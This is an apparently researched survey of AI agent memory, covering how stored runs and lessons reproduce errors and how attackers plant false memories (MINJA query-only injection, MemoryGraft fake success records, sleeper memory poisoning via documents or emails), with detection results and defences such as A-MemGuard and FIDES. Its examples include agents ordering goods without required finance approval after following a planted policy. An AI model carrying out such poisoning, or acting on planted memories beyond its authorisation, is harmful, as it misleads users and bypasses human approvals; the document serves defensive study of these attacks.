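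The runs that the second rule deleted had tasks about as similar to the new tasks as the surviving runs did, but the agent's new outputs were much less similar to the deleted runs' outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this "misaligned experience replay". The search retrieves such a run because its task is similar, but the run doesn't work as an example. They apply the term to outdated runs as well as irrelevant ones, although no price or policy changed during their tests. The closest they came to testing such a change was sorting the tasks into three groups, so that the agent met one kind after another.

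### When a deleted rule comes back

Many harnesses store lessons instead of whole runs. Lessons are short rules that a model infers from past runs. They are easier to reuse, but the model has to guess which of a run's many actions led to its success or failure. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong guess in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. According to a stored rule, a task involving a lamp was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The run that the rule came from contradicted it, but the agent saw only the rule and failed a task that it could solve without memory.

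Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call "error reproduction":

old lesson → run that follows it → new lesson inferred from that run

Suppose the refund agent's store contains the lesson "approve late requests if the product is faulty", and the agent follows it in ten runs. A developer then deletes the lesson. The ten approvals are still in the store, and a model that summarises them could easily infer the same lesson again. Any other lessons a model has already drawn from those runs also remain, unless the developer finds and deletes them too.

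Wang and colleagues split one turn of this cycle into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the runs being summarised include one made with a faulty lesson in the context, α the chance that the new lesson is then also faulty, and η the chance that the harness stores it. The chance of all three is qαη. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, a new faulty lesson would enter the store in 10% of summaries. A developer can reduce any of the three, for example by excluding affected runs to lower q or checking new lessons before storing them to lower η.

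The evidence that this cycle occurs in practice is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often when they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, and in one setting the difference was 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the ancestor and its descendants look harmful. The paper also doesn't give the number of lessons in each group.

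The evidence is better for a more direct route, in which the model sees its old lessons while it writes new ones. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 learn from a long series of grid puzzles with correct solutions. When it could add lessons but not edit old ones, it later solved 50.0% of puzzles if it had seen the earlier lessons while writing, and 70.0% if the harness had hidden them. It solved 43.2% when it had to keep rewriting its lessons, and 76.6% when it had the raw puzzles and solutions instead of lessons.

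### Rebuilding the guidance for each task

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the harness does the following:

1. It looks up similar past tasks in a log, which records what kind of guidance the agent used and whether it succeeded.
2. It chooses one of four kinds of guidance: the past runs themselves, patterns of action from successful runs, an overall strategy from successful runs, or warnings from failed ones.
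3. It retrieves suitable runs, and a model writes the guidance from them. If the choice was the runs themselves, the harness passes them on unchanged.
4. After the task, it stores the run and the outcome and throws the guidance away.

In step 2, the harness picks the kind of guidance with the highest value of r + c√(ln N / n). r is the average reward this kind earned on similar tasks, with more weight on close and recent ones. N is the number of log entries consulted, n is the number of those entries that used this kind, and c is a constant. The second term favours kinds the agent has rarely tried. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty if writing the guidance took an extra call to the model.

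In a constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. With N = 10 and c = 0.5, warnings have an average reward of 0.65 from two uses, so they score 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, ahead of an overall strategy at 0.84. The model reads three failed runs, including one in which the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. It then writes warnings, such as not to heat an object before picking it up.

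Wang and colleagues tested the design with three open-weight models on ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop and the science game ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks. The table shows averages across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent stored | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 53.5% | 9.5 |
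| Lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Runs and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Runs, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 9.3 |

Success rises substantially, but the number of calls barely falls. In five of the nine combinations, Anti-Persistence needed more calls than storing runs alone. The number of calls also doesn't show how much text they contain.

A closer comparison used the same method to write guidance and varied only whether the harness stored it. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld was 54.7% when the harness discarded the guidance and 26.7% when the harness stored it. In three other combinations, discarding the guidance was better by 3.3 to 12.3 points.

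These results don't show that error reproduction caused the difference, because a stored lesson can also do harm directly. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave Anti-Persistence a fixed set of lessons that GPT-5.5 had approved. Success on WebShop fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, even though no new lessons could be added.

Anti-Persistence also leaves part of the cycle in place. The ten wrongly approved refunds would still be in the memory store, and a model that wrote new guidance from them might well recommend approving another refund like them.

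### Benefit against harm

Despite these problems, memory usually helped in Wang's experiments. An agent without memory averaged about 41%, less than all four designs in the table. But with Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, the agent that stored both runs and lessons succeeded in 7.2% of tasks, compared with 9.4% without memory.

An average score can hide failures on tasks the agent used to solve, so Lee and colleagues measure two rates. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, and regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it fails with memory. Without memory, their agent scored 79.5 on average across eight sets of tasks. Three older memory methods raised this only to between 80.3 and 81.7. Their own system, WikiTrace, lets the agent trace each lesson back to the run it came from. The agent scored 90.2 with WikiTrace, and 87.0 when it had the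 same lessons but no access to the runs.

WikiTrace's regression rate was 4.5%, compared with 6.5% for the lessons alone. Some regression happens by chance. When the researchers ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved, so a developer who blamed memory for every new failure would overestimate the harm.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times out of three without it, to find failures that memory caused. It traced 184 of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in only 70 of them. In the other 114, the agent had applied a valid lesson to the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one. Checking that lessons are true would therefore miss most of these failures. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly finds that lessons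 often help with cases close to the original but can hurt performance on cases just outside their proper scope, especially when the lessons are broad.

More experience doesn't necessarily make memory better. Zhang and colleagues let agents manage their own memory over 400 steps of grid puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
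| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best result in a series is partly luck, so the fall from it looks larger than it is. Comparing the results with those of runs without memory avoids this problem, and only Claude Sonnet 5 was still ahead of its no-memory runs at the end.

### What a successful outcome leaves out

The simplest rule is to store only runs that succeeded. Xiong's results show that this removes many bad examples, but a run's outcome depends only partly on the agent's decisions.

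A good decision can fail by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) set up 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In one condition, the better tool had just failed because of a temporary error, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with the full record of both tools in its context.

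Across 11 current models, agents chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time in sessions with this lesson, compared with 0.4% in sessions with an irrelevant note. Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of these choices are defensible, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. The effect was 4.2 percentage points when the record stated that failures were independent and 18.1 when it did not. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand reduced the overall rate to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and letting the model conclude that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

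A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on the models' next choice, but these models could see hundreds of past results for each tool. An agent that has only the lesson, or only the one successful run, has no such record to compare it with.

A run can also succeed despite a bad step. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that a harness may store a workflow as a general skill when the workflow succeeded only because of a shortcut in one benchmark. In the toner example, the cartridges arrive whether or not finance approved the order, so a harness that counts delivery as success will store an unapproved order as a good example.

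A check made when a run is stored cannot catch later changes. The March toner order was correct and successful, so even the strict check would have kept it. The price has since risen, so the run is now a bad example even though the order was correct at the time. The same applies to a run that used a permission the company has since withdrawn.

Deleting stored runs that lead to bad results when used as examples would eventually help, but slowly. Suppose the March order has served as an example 20 times, all with good results, before the price rises. Xiong and colleagues set the deletion threshold for EHRAgent at an average score of 0.7. After eight bad orders, the average would be 20/28, or 0.71, so the harness would delete the run only after the ninth. The harness also may not count an order as bad if it goes through at the wrong total.

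Some changes are obvious, as when a button disappears from a website and the agent's next click fails, but they can still hurt performance. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites work by El Hattami and colleagues in which agents with stored workflows lost 11 to 14 points after a web interface changed. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments where some of the rules changed without notice. Stored experience improved performance overall. After a change, the agents kept much of what was still valid but did not finish making the necessary updates. They could also fail when the stored experience was correct.

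*Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026), a small study of web shopping tasks, notes that an agent's final answer can be right even when a stored instruction has become wrong for the task. A harness that checks only the answer would then keep the instruction. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), almost no system rechecks a stored procedure when reusing it.

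## How do attackers plant false memories and examples?

An agent that doesn't recheck its stored procedures will also follow ones that somebody else put there. Suppose a supplier's price list includes the false statement that the company has standing approval for all toner orders. The agent reads the list while comparing prices and saves the statement as company policy. Months later, an employee asks for $2,900 worth of cartridges, and the agent follows the saved policy and orders them without asking finance.

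In a memory attack, text from an untrusted source enters the agent's persistent memory, and the harness either doesn't record where the text came from or ignores that record. During a later task, the agent retrieves the text and treats it as its own knowledge or as a past success. These attacks fall under OWASP's category of memory and context poisoning.

In O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia says an assistant may act on a false memory weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

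### Writing, retrieval and use

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

- The text contains a command to save something, and the agent obeys.
- The developer has told the agent to save anything relevant, and the model decides that the text qualifies.
- Compaction turns part of the history into a lasting note.
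- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Only the first requires the attacker to write a command. In the other three, the model chooses what to store, so text that merely looks useful can be enough. (Compaction can also credit a stranger's approval to the user, as the tests of coding agents showed.)

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) splits an attack into three stages that must all succeed: the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Published success rates often cover only one stage, so two similar percentages may reflect very different levels of danger.

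### An attack through ordinary questions

AgentPoison, an early attack from 2024, required an attacker who could directly insert or change records in the agent's memory, according to *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026). In March 2025, Dong, Xu and colleagues introduced MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showing that an ordinary user could plant records just by asking the agent questions.

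The attacker in this scenario can't edit the agent's memory or other people's requests. The attack only works if the agent keeps one memory for all its users, because a record from the attacker's session has to serve as an example in the victim's. The attacker's questions lead the agent to reason, for instance, that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent writes this reasoning itself, and the harness stores it like any other past run. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the harness retrieves the record as a few-shot example, and the agent may look up the wrong person.

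Dong and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. EHRAgent, the medical agent from the experiments on self-collected examples, used two databases of patient records. RAP shopped in a simulated online store, and the third agent answered multiple-choice questions. For each combination, they chose nine pairs of things to swap, such as two patients, two drugs or two products.

| Agent and task | False record planted | Later request hijacked |
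|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, swapping patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, swapping drugs | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP with GPT-4, swapping products | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP with GPT-4o, swapping products | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, planting succeeded 98.2% of the time and the later effect occurred 76.8% of the time. The medical and shopping agents still worked almost normally on requests that didn't involve the swapped items, so routine use would give little warning.

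RAP stored a run only if the user was satisfied with it. This check removes many honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop a user who is the attacker. Giving each user a separate memory would hinder such an attacker, though Dong and colleagues reply that the attacker could take over the victim's account. That is a much stronger assumption than the one that made MINJA notable.

### Were the conditions realistic?

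In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues criticised the MINJA experiments for their "idealized conditions", particularly the agents' nearly empty memories. They repeated the attack on a medical agent with two smaller models, first with an empty memory and then with six correct records, two of which concerned the patient targeted by the attack.

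| Model | Memory beforehand | False record planted | Later request hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six correct records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six correct records | 99.95% | 0% |

Llama accepted the false claim almost every time but never used the wrong patient's data afterwards. Sunil and colleagues think the correct records set a pattern that the model followed instead of the planted claim. If so, correct few-shot examples can protect an agent through the same pattern-following that makes poisoned examples dangerous.

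Dong and colleagues had also tested fuller memories. As the number of harmless requests from other users rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients but stayed above 80% for swapped drugs and products. In their main set-up, though, these harmless requests never mentioned the patient, drug or product under attack. This matters because the harness retrieves only the few records most similar to the new request. Records about other patients mostly don't compete for those places, as correct records about the same patient would.

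This makes the criticism persuasive for a hospital where staff have often asked about the patient before, but less so for a new patient or a product nobody has bought yet. Sunil's evidence is also thin, covering one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. The attacker made two attempts, compared with 15 in Dong's test, though doubling the two to four had no significant effect. Dong's harness compared the meanings of requests, while Sunil's compared them letter by letter, which may also have favoured the correct records.

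### False records of success

MINJA plants a wrong connection between two things. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, December 2025) describes an attack of the same name that plants false records of successful jobs as precedents. The records recommend an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a data check or uploading files to an outside server, and carry labels like "validated" and "safe".

The attacker supplies a document, such as the introductory notes in a software project, and never needs to talk to the agent. But the attack works only if the agent reads the document and runs the code in it, which builds the store of false records. Srivastava and He describe their setting as closer to one where the attacker has inside knowledge, because the attacker knows which files the agent will read. If the agent runs the attacker's code, the attacker may also have more direct ways to do damage.

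The researchers tested the attack on DataInterpreter, a data analysis agent from the MetaGPT project, running on GPT-4o. The store held 100 harmless records and 10 false ones. Across 12 ordinary requests, the harness retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were false. The false records made up only 9% of the store, but the researchers had worded them to resemble common requests. The harness also searched by shared words and by meaning, and a record needed to match on only one.

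The 47.9% is a share of retrieved records. The paper concludes that the agent adopted the shortcuts but does not report how often. The store was also artificial, since the researchers wrote both the harmless and the false records. Records from an agent's own history might compete better with false ones, as correct records did in Sunil's test.

| | MINJA | MemoryGraft |
|---|---|---|
| Access assumed | Ordinary user of an agent with shared memory | Can supply files that the agent reads and whose code it runs |
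| What it plants | Past answers with a false connection | Past successes with an unsafe shortcut |
| Agents | Medical, shopping and question-answering agents | One data analysis agent |
| Writing | 98.2% | No rate; the attacker's document builds the store |
| Retrieval | No separate rate | 47.9% of retrieved records |
| Use in a later task | 76.8% | No rate |

### Sleeper memories

Personal assistants usually keep a separate memory for each user, which would stop MINJA in its basic form. In May 2026 Pulipaka and colleagues tested an attack that doesn't need users to share a memory. The attacker controls only a document, web page or email that the user asks the assistant to read. Through it, the attacker tries to make the assistant store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The researchers call this "sleeper memory poisoning" because the memory has no effect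 until a later conversation touches on its subject.

They tested 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. In 500, the memory was meant to change the assistant's conversation, and in the other 200, its actions. They then placed false memories among harmless ones, started a new session, and measured retrieval and use separately. The table shows the results for memories meant to change actions, when the model decided what to save and the later task was related to the memory.

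| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The assistants retrieved 94% to 98% of the false memories for related tasks, but only 13% to 18% for unrelated ones. The models were also much less likely to act on unrelated memories, doing so only 6% to 17% of the time when one was in the context. A false memory about toner approvals would rarely affect an assistant that is booking a flight, so it would be hard to notice before the next toner order.

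The differences between models come mostly from the first stage. Multiplying the three rates gives about 69% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are rough because the researchers measured the stages separately. Their own estimates for the whole attack range from 3% to 66% when the memory concerns actions and the task is related to it, and from 0% to 5% when the task is unrelated.

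The paper's best-known figure, 60–89%, is the share of cases in which a model acted on a related memory after retrieving it. The introduction once calls this range a retrieval rate, but the results table shows that it measures use.

Claude's low storage rate applies mainly to memories about actions. When the false memory was about conversation, Claude stored it 64.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.8%. The rate also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories in the harnesses the researchers used for Claude or Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. Claude remained comparatively resistant to false memories about actions even in more permissive harnesses, and the researchers suggest its safety training as a reason.

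How often planted memories are stored also depends on the strength of the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues used one model to write the planted text and another to criticise it, over many rounds. With an older method, which adds a fake user review to the document, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of the memories about conversation. A developer who tested only the older method might have thought the assistant was nearly safe.

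### Which memory designs are most exposed?

More useful memory is often easier to poison, because a harness that saves and recalls more also saves and recalls more of what an attacker wrote. Dash and colleagues found this with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks. They compared OpenClaw, the assistant from the inbox incident, with HERMES, an agent from Nous Research. Both ran on gpt-oss-120b. The columns on use include only false memories that the agent had stored.

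| Type of attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used later | HERMES, stored | HERMES, used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
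| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |

Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives the chance that an attack both enters memory and changes a later answer. For false records of success, that chance is about 4% in OpenClaw and 26% in HERMES. For plausible false facts, it is about 0.5% in OpenClaw and 27% in HERMES.

Dash and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. HERMES is told to save more and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters, so more of what it reads ends up in storage. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model decides to search for them. Placing memories in the system prompt could give them more authority, since the system prompt ranks highest, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of always having them in context.

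The third row shows repetition at work again. Summarising models took a repeated claim for an important one and kept it.

Unlike OpenClaw, HERMES also turns finished tasks into procedures. Attackers got an unsafe step into a procedure in 58.3% of attempts, and it affected 61.7% of the later tasks tested. HERMES revises its procedures as it uses them and counts every step that ran without an error as confirmed. A planted step that causes no error could therefore become more established each time the agent follows it.

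These are two complete agents that run on the same model but differ in many other ways. *MemoryDojo* compares memory systems more directly by connecting five of them to the same agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent worked through a series of tasks, and the researchers planted text in a tool result in the first. They then counted how many later tasks the text affected, using both a plain version and one they had optimised for each system.

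| Memory system | Form of memory | Later tasks that retrieved the plain text | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core memory | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
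| Graphiti | Graph of facts | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the systems stored the planted text in about 98% of runs or more, so they differed mainly in what happened afterwards. A-MEM returns whole notes, and Memora can return the original episode along with a fact. Graphiti also stores the episode but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one run the researchers examined, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word but left it out of every answer. Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the text. It kept some form of the text in 60.8% of runs, possibly because a model extracts facts from each session and drops the rest.

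The text could also spread. When the agent retrieved it and did what the attacker wanted, the harness stored that session too, adding a second record of the same behaviour to the memory. With the optimised text in A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any planted content retrieved at least one of these additional records. The researchers suggest that several records together can make the instruction look like an established requirement. The same false agreement arises when an agent's one wrong refund turns into three precedents, except that here the attacker supplied the first case.

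No system was the safest or the weakest in every test. When the researchers filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations and then mixed tasks from different areas of work, the share of later tasks affected dropped to 5.3% in Memora, 4.7% in A-MEM and zero in Letta, which had been the most exposed to optimised text. The crowded memory probably kept the planted text out of Letta's core memory. This supports Sunil's point that experiments with empty memories exaggerate the danger. But some risk remains, because Memora's affected tasks were spread over many runs, and at least one later task went wrong in 45% of runs.

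### Why prompt injection defences miss false memories

Many false memories, like the one in the supplier's price list, contain no commands for a prompt injection detector to find. Dash and colleagues ran four such detectors on their attacks and grouped the results by whether the text had recognisable signs of an attack, such as a command to save something.

| Detector | Caught, with signs | Caught, without signs | False alarms on harmless text |
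|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for texts without signs of an attack to 46.7%, but slightly lowered its rate for more obvious texts. Adapting PromptArmor, which uses a large model as its judge, did not improve its results. A false network policy can look just like a true one, so judging it requires knowing where it came from or what the agent is allowed to store, and the text contains neither.

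Dong and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they had GPT-4o screen the questions used in MINJA. When they described the trick used on the medical agent, GPT-4o caught 261 of 270 attacks on that agent but none on the other two. When they instead gave it a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught more of the attacks on the other two agents, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about one of the medical databases.

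Some attacks leave no false record to find. The attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* builds its effect from several tasks and memories that are each harmless. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) examine the wider problem in *MemForm*, a benchmark of 1,016 cases in which something interferes with how an agent forms its memory. In some the interference is a false record, but others use only genuine, successful experiences and change one of three things:

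- **Scope:** the experiences come from a narrower range of situations than the lesson the agent draws from them.
- **Selection:** the agent keeps a misleading subset of its experiences.
- **Order:** the agent processes the same experiences in a different sequence.

All three often changed the agent's behaviour. For DeepSeek V4 Flash on multiple-choice questions, the success rates were 70.4% for scope, 68.9% for selection and 56.8% for order. Pan and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without memory and with clean memory, so these rates exclude mistakes it would have made anyway.

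The scope result resembles the earlier finding that valid lessons hurt performance just outside their range. With its memory manipulated in this way, DeepSeek behaved correctly on 99.4% of questions within the original range but on 26.7% of those outside it. In the selection test, access to all the experiences raised correct behaviour from 28.8% to 96.2%, but it also gave the model more evidence. A keyword filter made no difference in any of the tests.

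Pan and colleagues set these conditions themselves, and an outsider may be unable to control which memories an agent keeps or the order in which it processes them. The agents also stored their memories as general policies, which probably made them more sensitive to order than agents that keep a plain list of records. The result still matters without an attacker, because ordinary use can also produce a narrow or one-sided set of experiences.

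### Outside the laboratory

Some of these attacks work on real products. Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had already succeeded in their tests and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22. The products therefore had no additional barrier that reliably stopped these attacks. The figures aren't a general success rate, because the researchers chose only attacks that had already worked.

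Cisco disclosed a memory flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed. Dash and colleagues also mention incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but don't say what happened or whether anyone was harmed. A flaw reported by researchers is evidence of a weakness, but not that anyone used it to attack users.

The best evidence that attackers actually plant false memories comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* reported that 31 companies had tried to plant favourable memories of themselves, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories meant for commercial manipulation were among the easiest to plant, while those meant to leak data were harder.

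No one knows how often such attempts change what an assistant recommends. Counting attempts doesn't measure this, and neither do the benchmarks, because researchers decide what the agent reads in them. The Zombie Agents attack did well in its original tests, but it relies on the agent storing the same text hundreds of times. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a memory system that removes duplicates would defeat it.

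## Which defences work?

A memory system that removes duplicates would stop an attack that depends on hundreds of copies, but not a single false price or an expired approval. The three kinds of unearned authority, which attach to claims, permissions and changing values, need different checks. Before relying on a claim, an agent needs to know its source and how many independent sources support it. It needs to look up a permission in a record that no model has written, and to read a changing value again before acting on it.

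### Checking claims

Grouping records by source keeps copies from being counted as independent agreement, if the harness can identify the copies. A harness can also evaluate each stored memory, alone or against other memories, before the agent uses it.

Judging memories one at a time has worked badly in tests. A memory such as "always put urgent-looking emails first" looks sensible on its own, but it can lead an agent to prioritise a phishing email. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, used the AgentPoison attack to put false records into the memory of EHRAgent, the medical agent. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time in all four set-ups. When a model audited each record, the attack still succeeded every time in three set-ups and 72% of the time in the fourth. A small trained classifier stopped at most 9% of attacks, and in one set-up it cut the agent's accuracy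 on normal tasks from 83.0% to 19.1%.

A-MemGuard, the researchers' own defence, compares memories with each other:

1. The harness retrieves several related memories, four in most of the tests.
2. For each memory separately, the model explains what it implies for the current request.
3. A program compares the explanations and drops any memory whose explanation differs too much from the rest.
4. The harness stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson, and the agent checks its plan against similar lessons before it acts.

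The table shows the results for EHRAgent, with two models and two ways of searching the memory (DPR and REALM).

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded with A-MemGuard | Normal accuracy, no defence | Normal accuracy, A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |

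This is much lower than 100%, but the reduction is smaller than the paper's headline figure of over 95%, which fits the retrieval stage better than the final result. On general knowledge questions, A-MemGuard lowered the final success rate by only 5 to 19 percentage points. Against MINJA, an attack carried out through ordinary questions, it lowered the success rate from about 67% to 26% with one model and from 66% to 23% with the other.

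A-MemGuard assumes that most of the memories it compares are correct. When they are, more memories help. In one set-up, using eight instead of four cut the attack's success rate from 36% to 4%. But if an agent's one wrong refund has already become three precedents, the correct record is the one that disagrees with the rest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard also fails when an attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree. The check needs at least two records, so when Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard for their benchmark, their version had to skip it whenever there was only one. A true record can also look suspicious because it differs from the others, as the first toner order at $58 might beside three at $40.

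*MemGuard* (2026), a different system despite its name, stores the results of checks with each memory, including how well the run went, how confident the checker was and which other memories conflict with it. Agents using it did better than those using ReasoningBank, the strongest of the other memory methods tested, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were 3.5 to 7.9 points on web tasks and 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and software tasks. A single check also helped, but less. These figures measure usefulness, not resistance to attack, but they are a good reason to store a record's verification status with it.

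False alarms are harder to predict than average accuracy suggests. Deshmukh and Das say in *MemShield* that no existing memory defence offers a limit on false alarms that still holds when the model changes. A developer who switches to a cheaper model would therefore have to measure false alarms again.

### Controlling permissions

Training models to rank instructions by source has had mixed results, and it covers only commands, not false statements of fact. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) classes this training as a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes attacks less likely to work but gives no strong assurance.

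Information-flow control leaves the decision to a program. Every piece of data carries a label, such as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both gets the label U. Before a tool call, the program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES on this principle:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out as trusted.
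2. When a tool returns untrusted text, such as an email, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or ask a second model that has no tools to extract something from it.
4. Before a consequential action, the program checks whether untrusted text was in the context when the model chose that action. If so, it blocks the call.

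A policy can make exceptions for very short answers. If the second model may only reply yes or no to "Does this email request a meeting?", an attacker can influence that answer but can't insert a new instruction.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. Without protection, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With policy checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined and rejected them. The result depends on the researchers having labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. Developers don't know in advance where attacks will arrive, so they would find it harder to label the right fields.

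The protection had a high cost in completed tasks, measured here without attacks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper's figure of 8% more tasks completed with FIDES is the difference between the last two rows, which average about 42% and 50%. The unprotected agent averages 84%. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same checks grew to 16 points, because o1 was better at working with variables. But a better model can't recover every lost task, because some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

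CaMeL, also from 2025, has the model write its plan in a restricted form of Python. A program then checks each tool call according to where its data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this works without retraining the model or seeing inside it, but that Python's flexibility makes strong guarantees difficult. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the same approach a more formal basis and reports holes in CaMeL's defences. Its own agent, tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks, also had to relax the rules for some types of task.

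Other successors try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *APPA* (2026) helps the agent find a permitted way to continue after a policy blocks it. None of 720 attacks succeeded, and agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks. Matched agents without the protection completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared policies on AgentDojo. Agents completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under one based on provenance. They completed 83.7% when a model chose in advance which tools the task needed, but that simpler defence let 20 injections through in Costa's tests.

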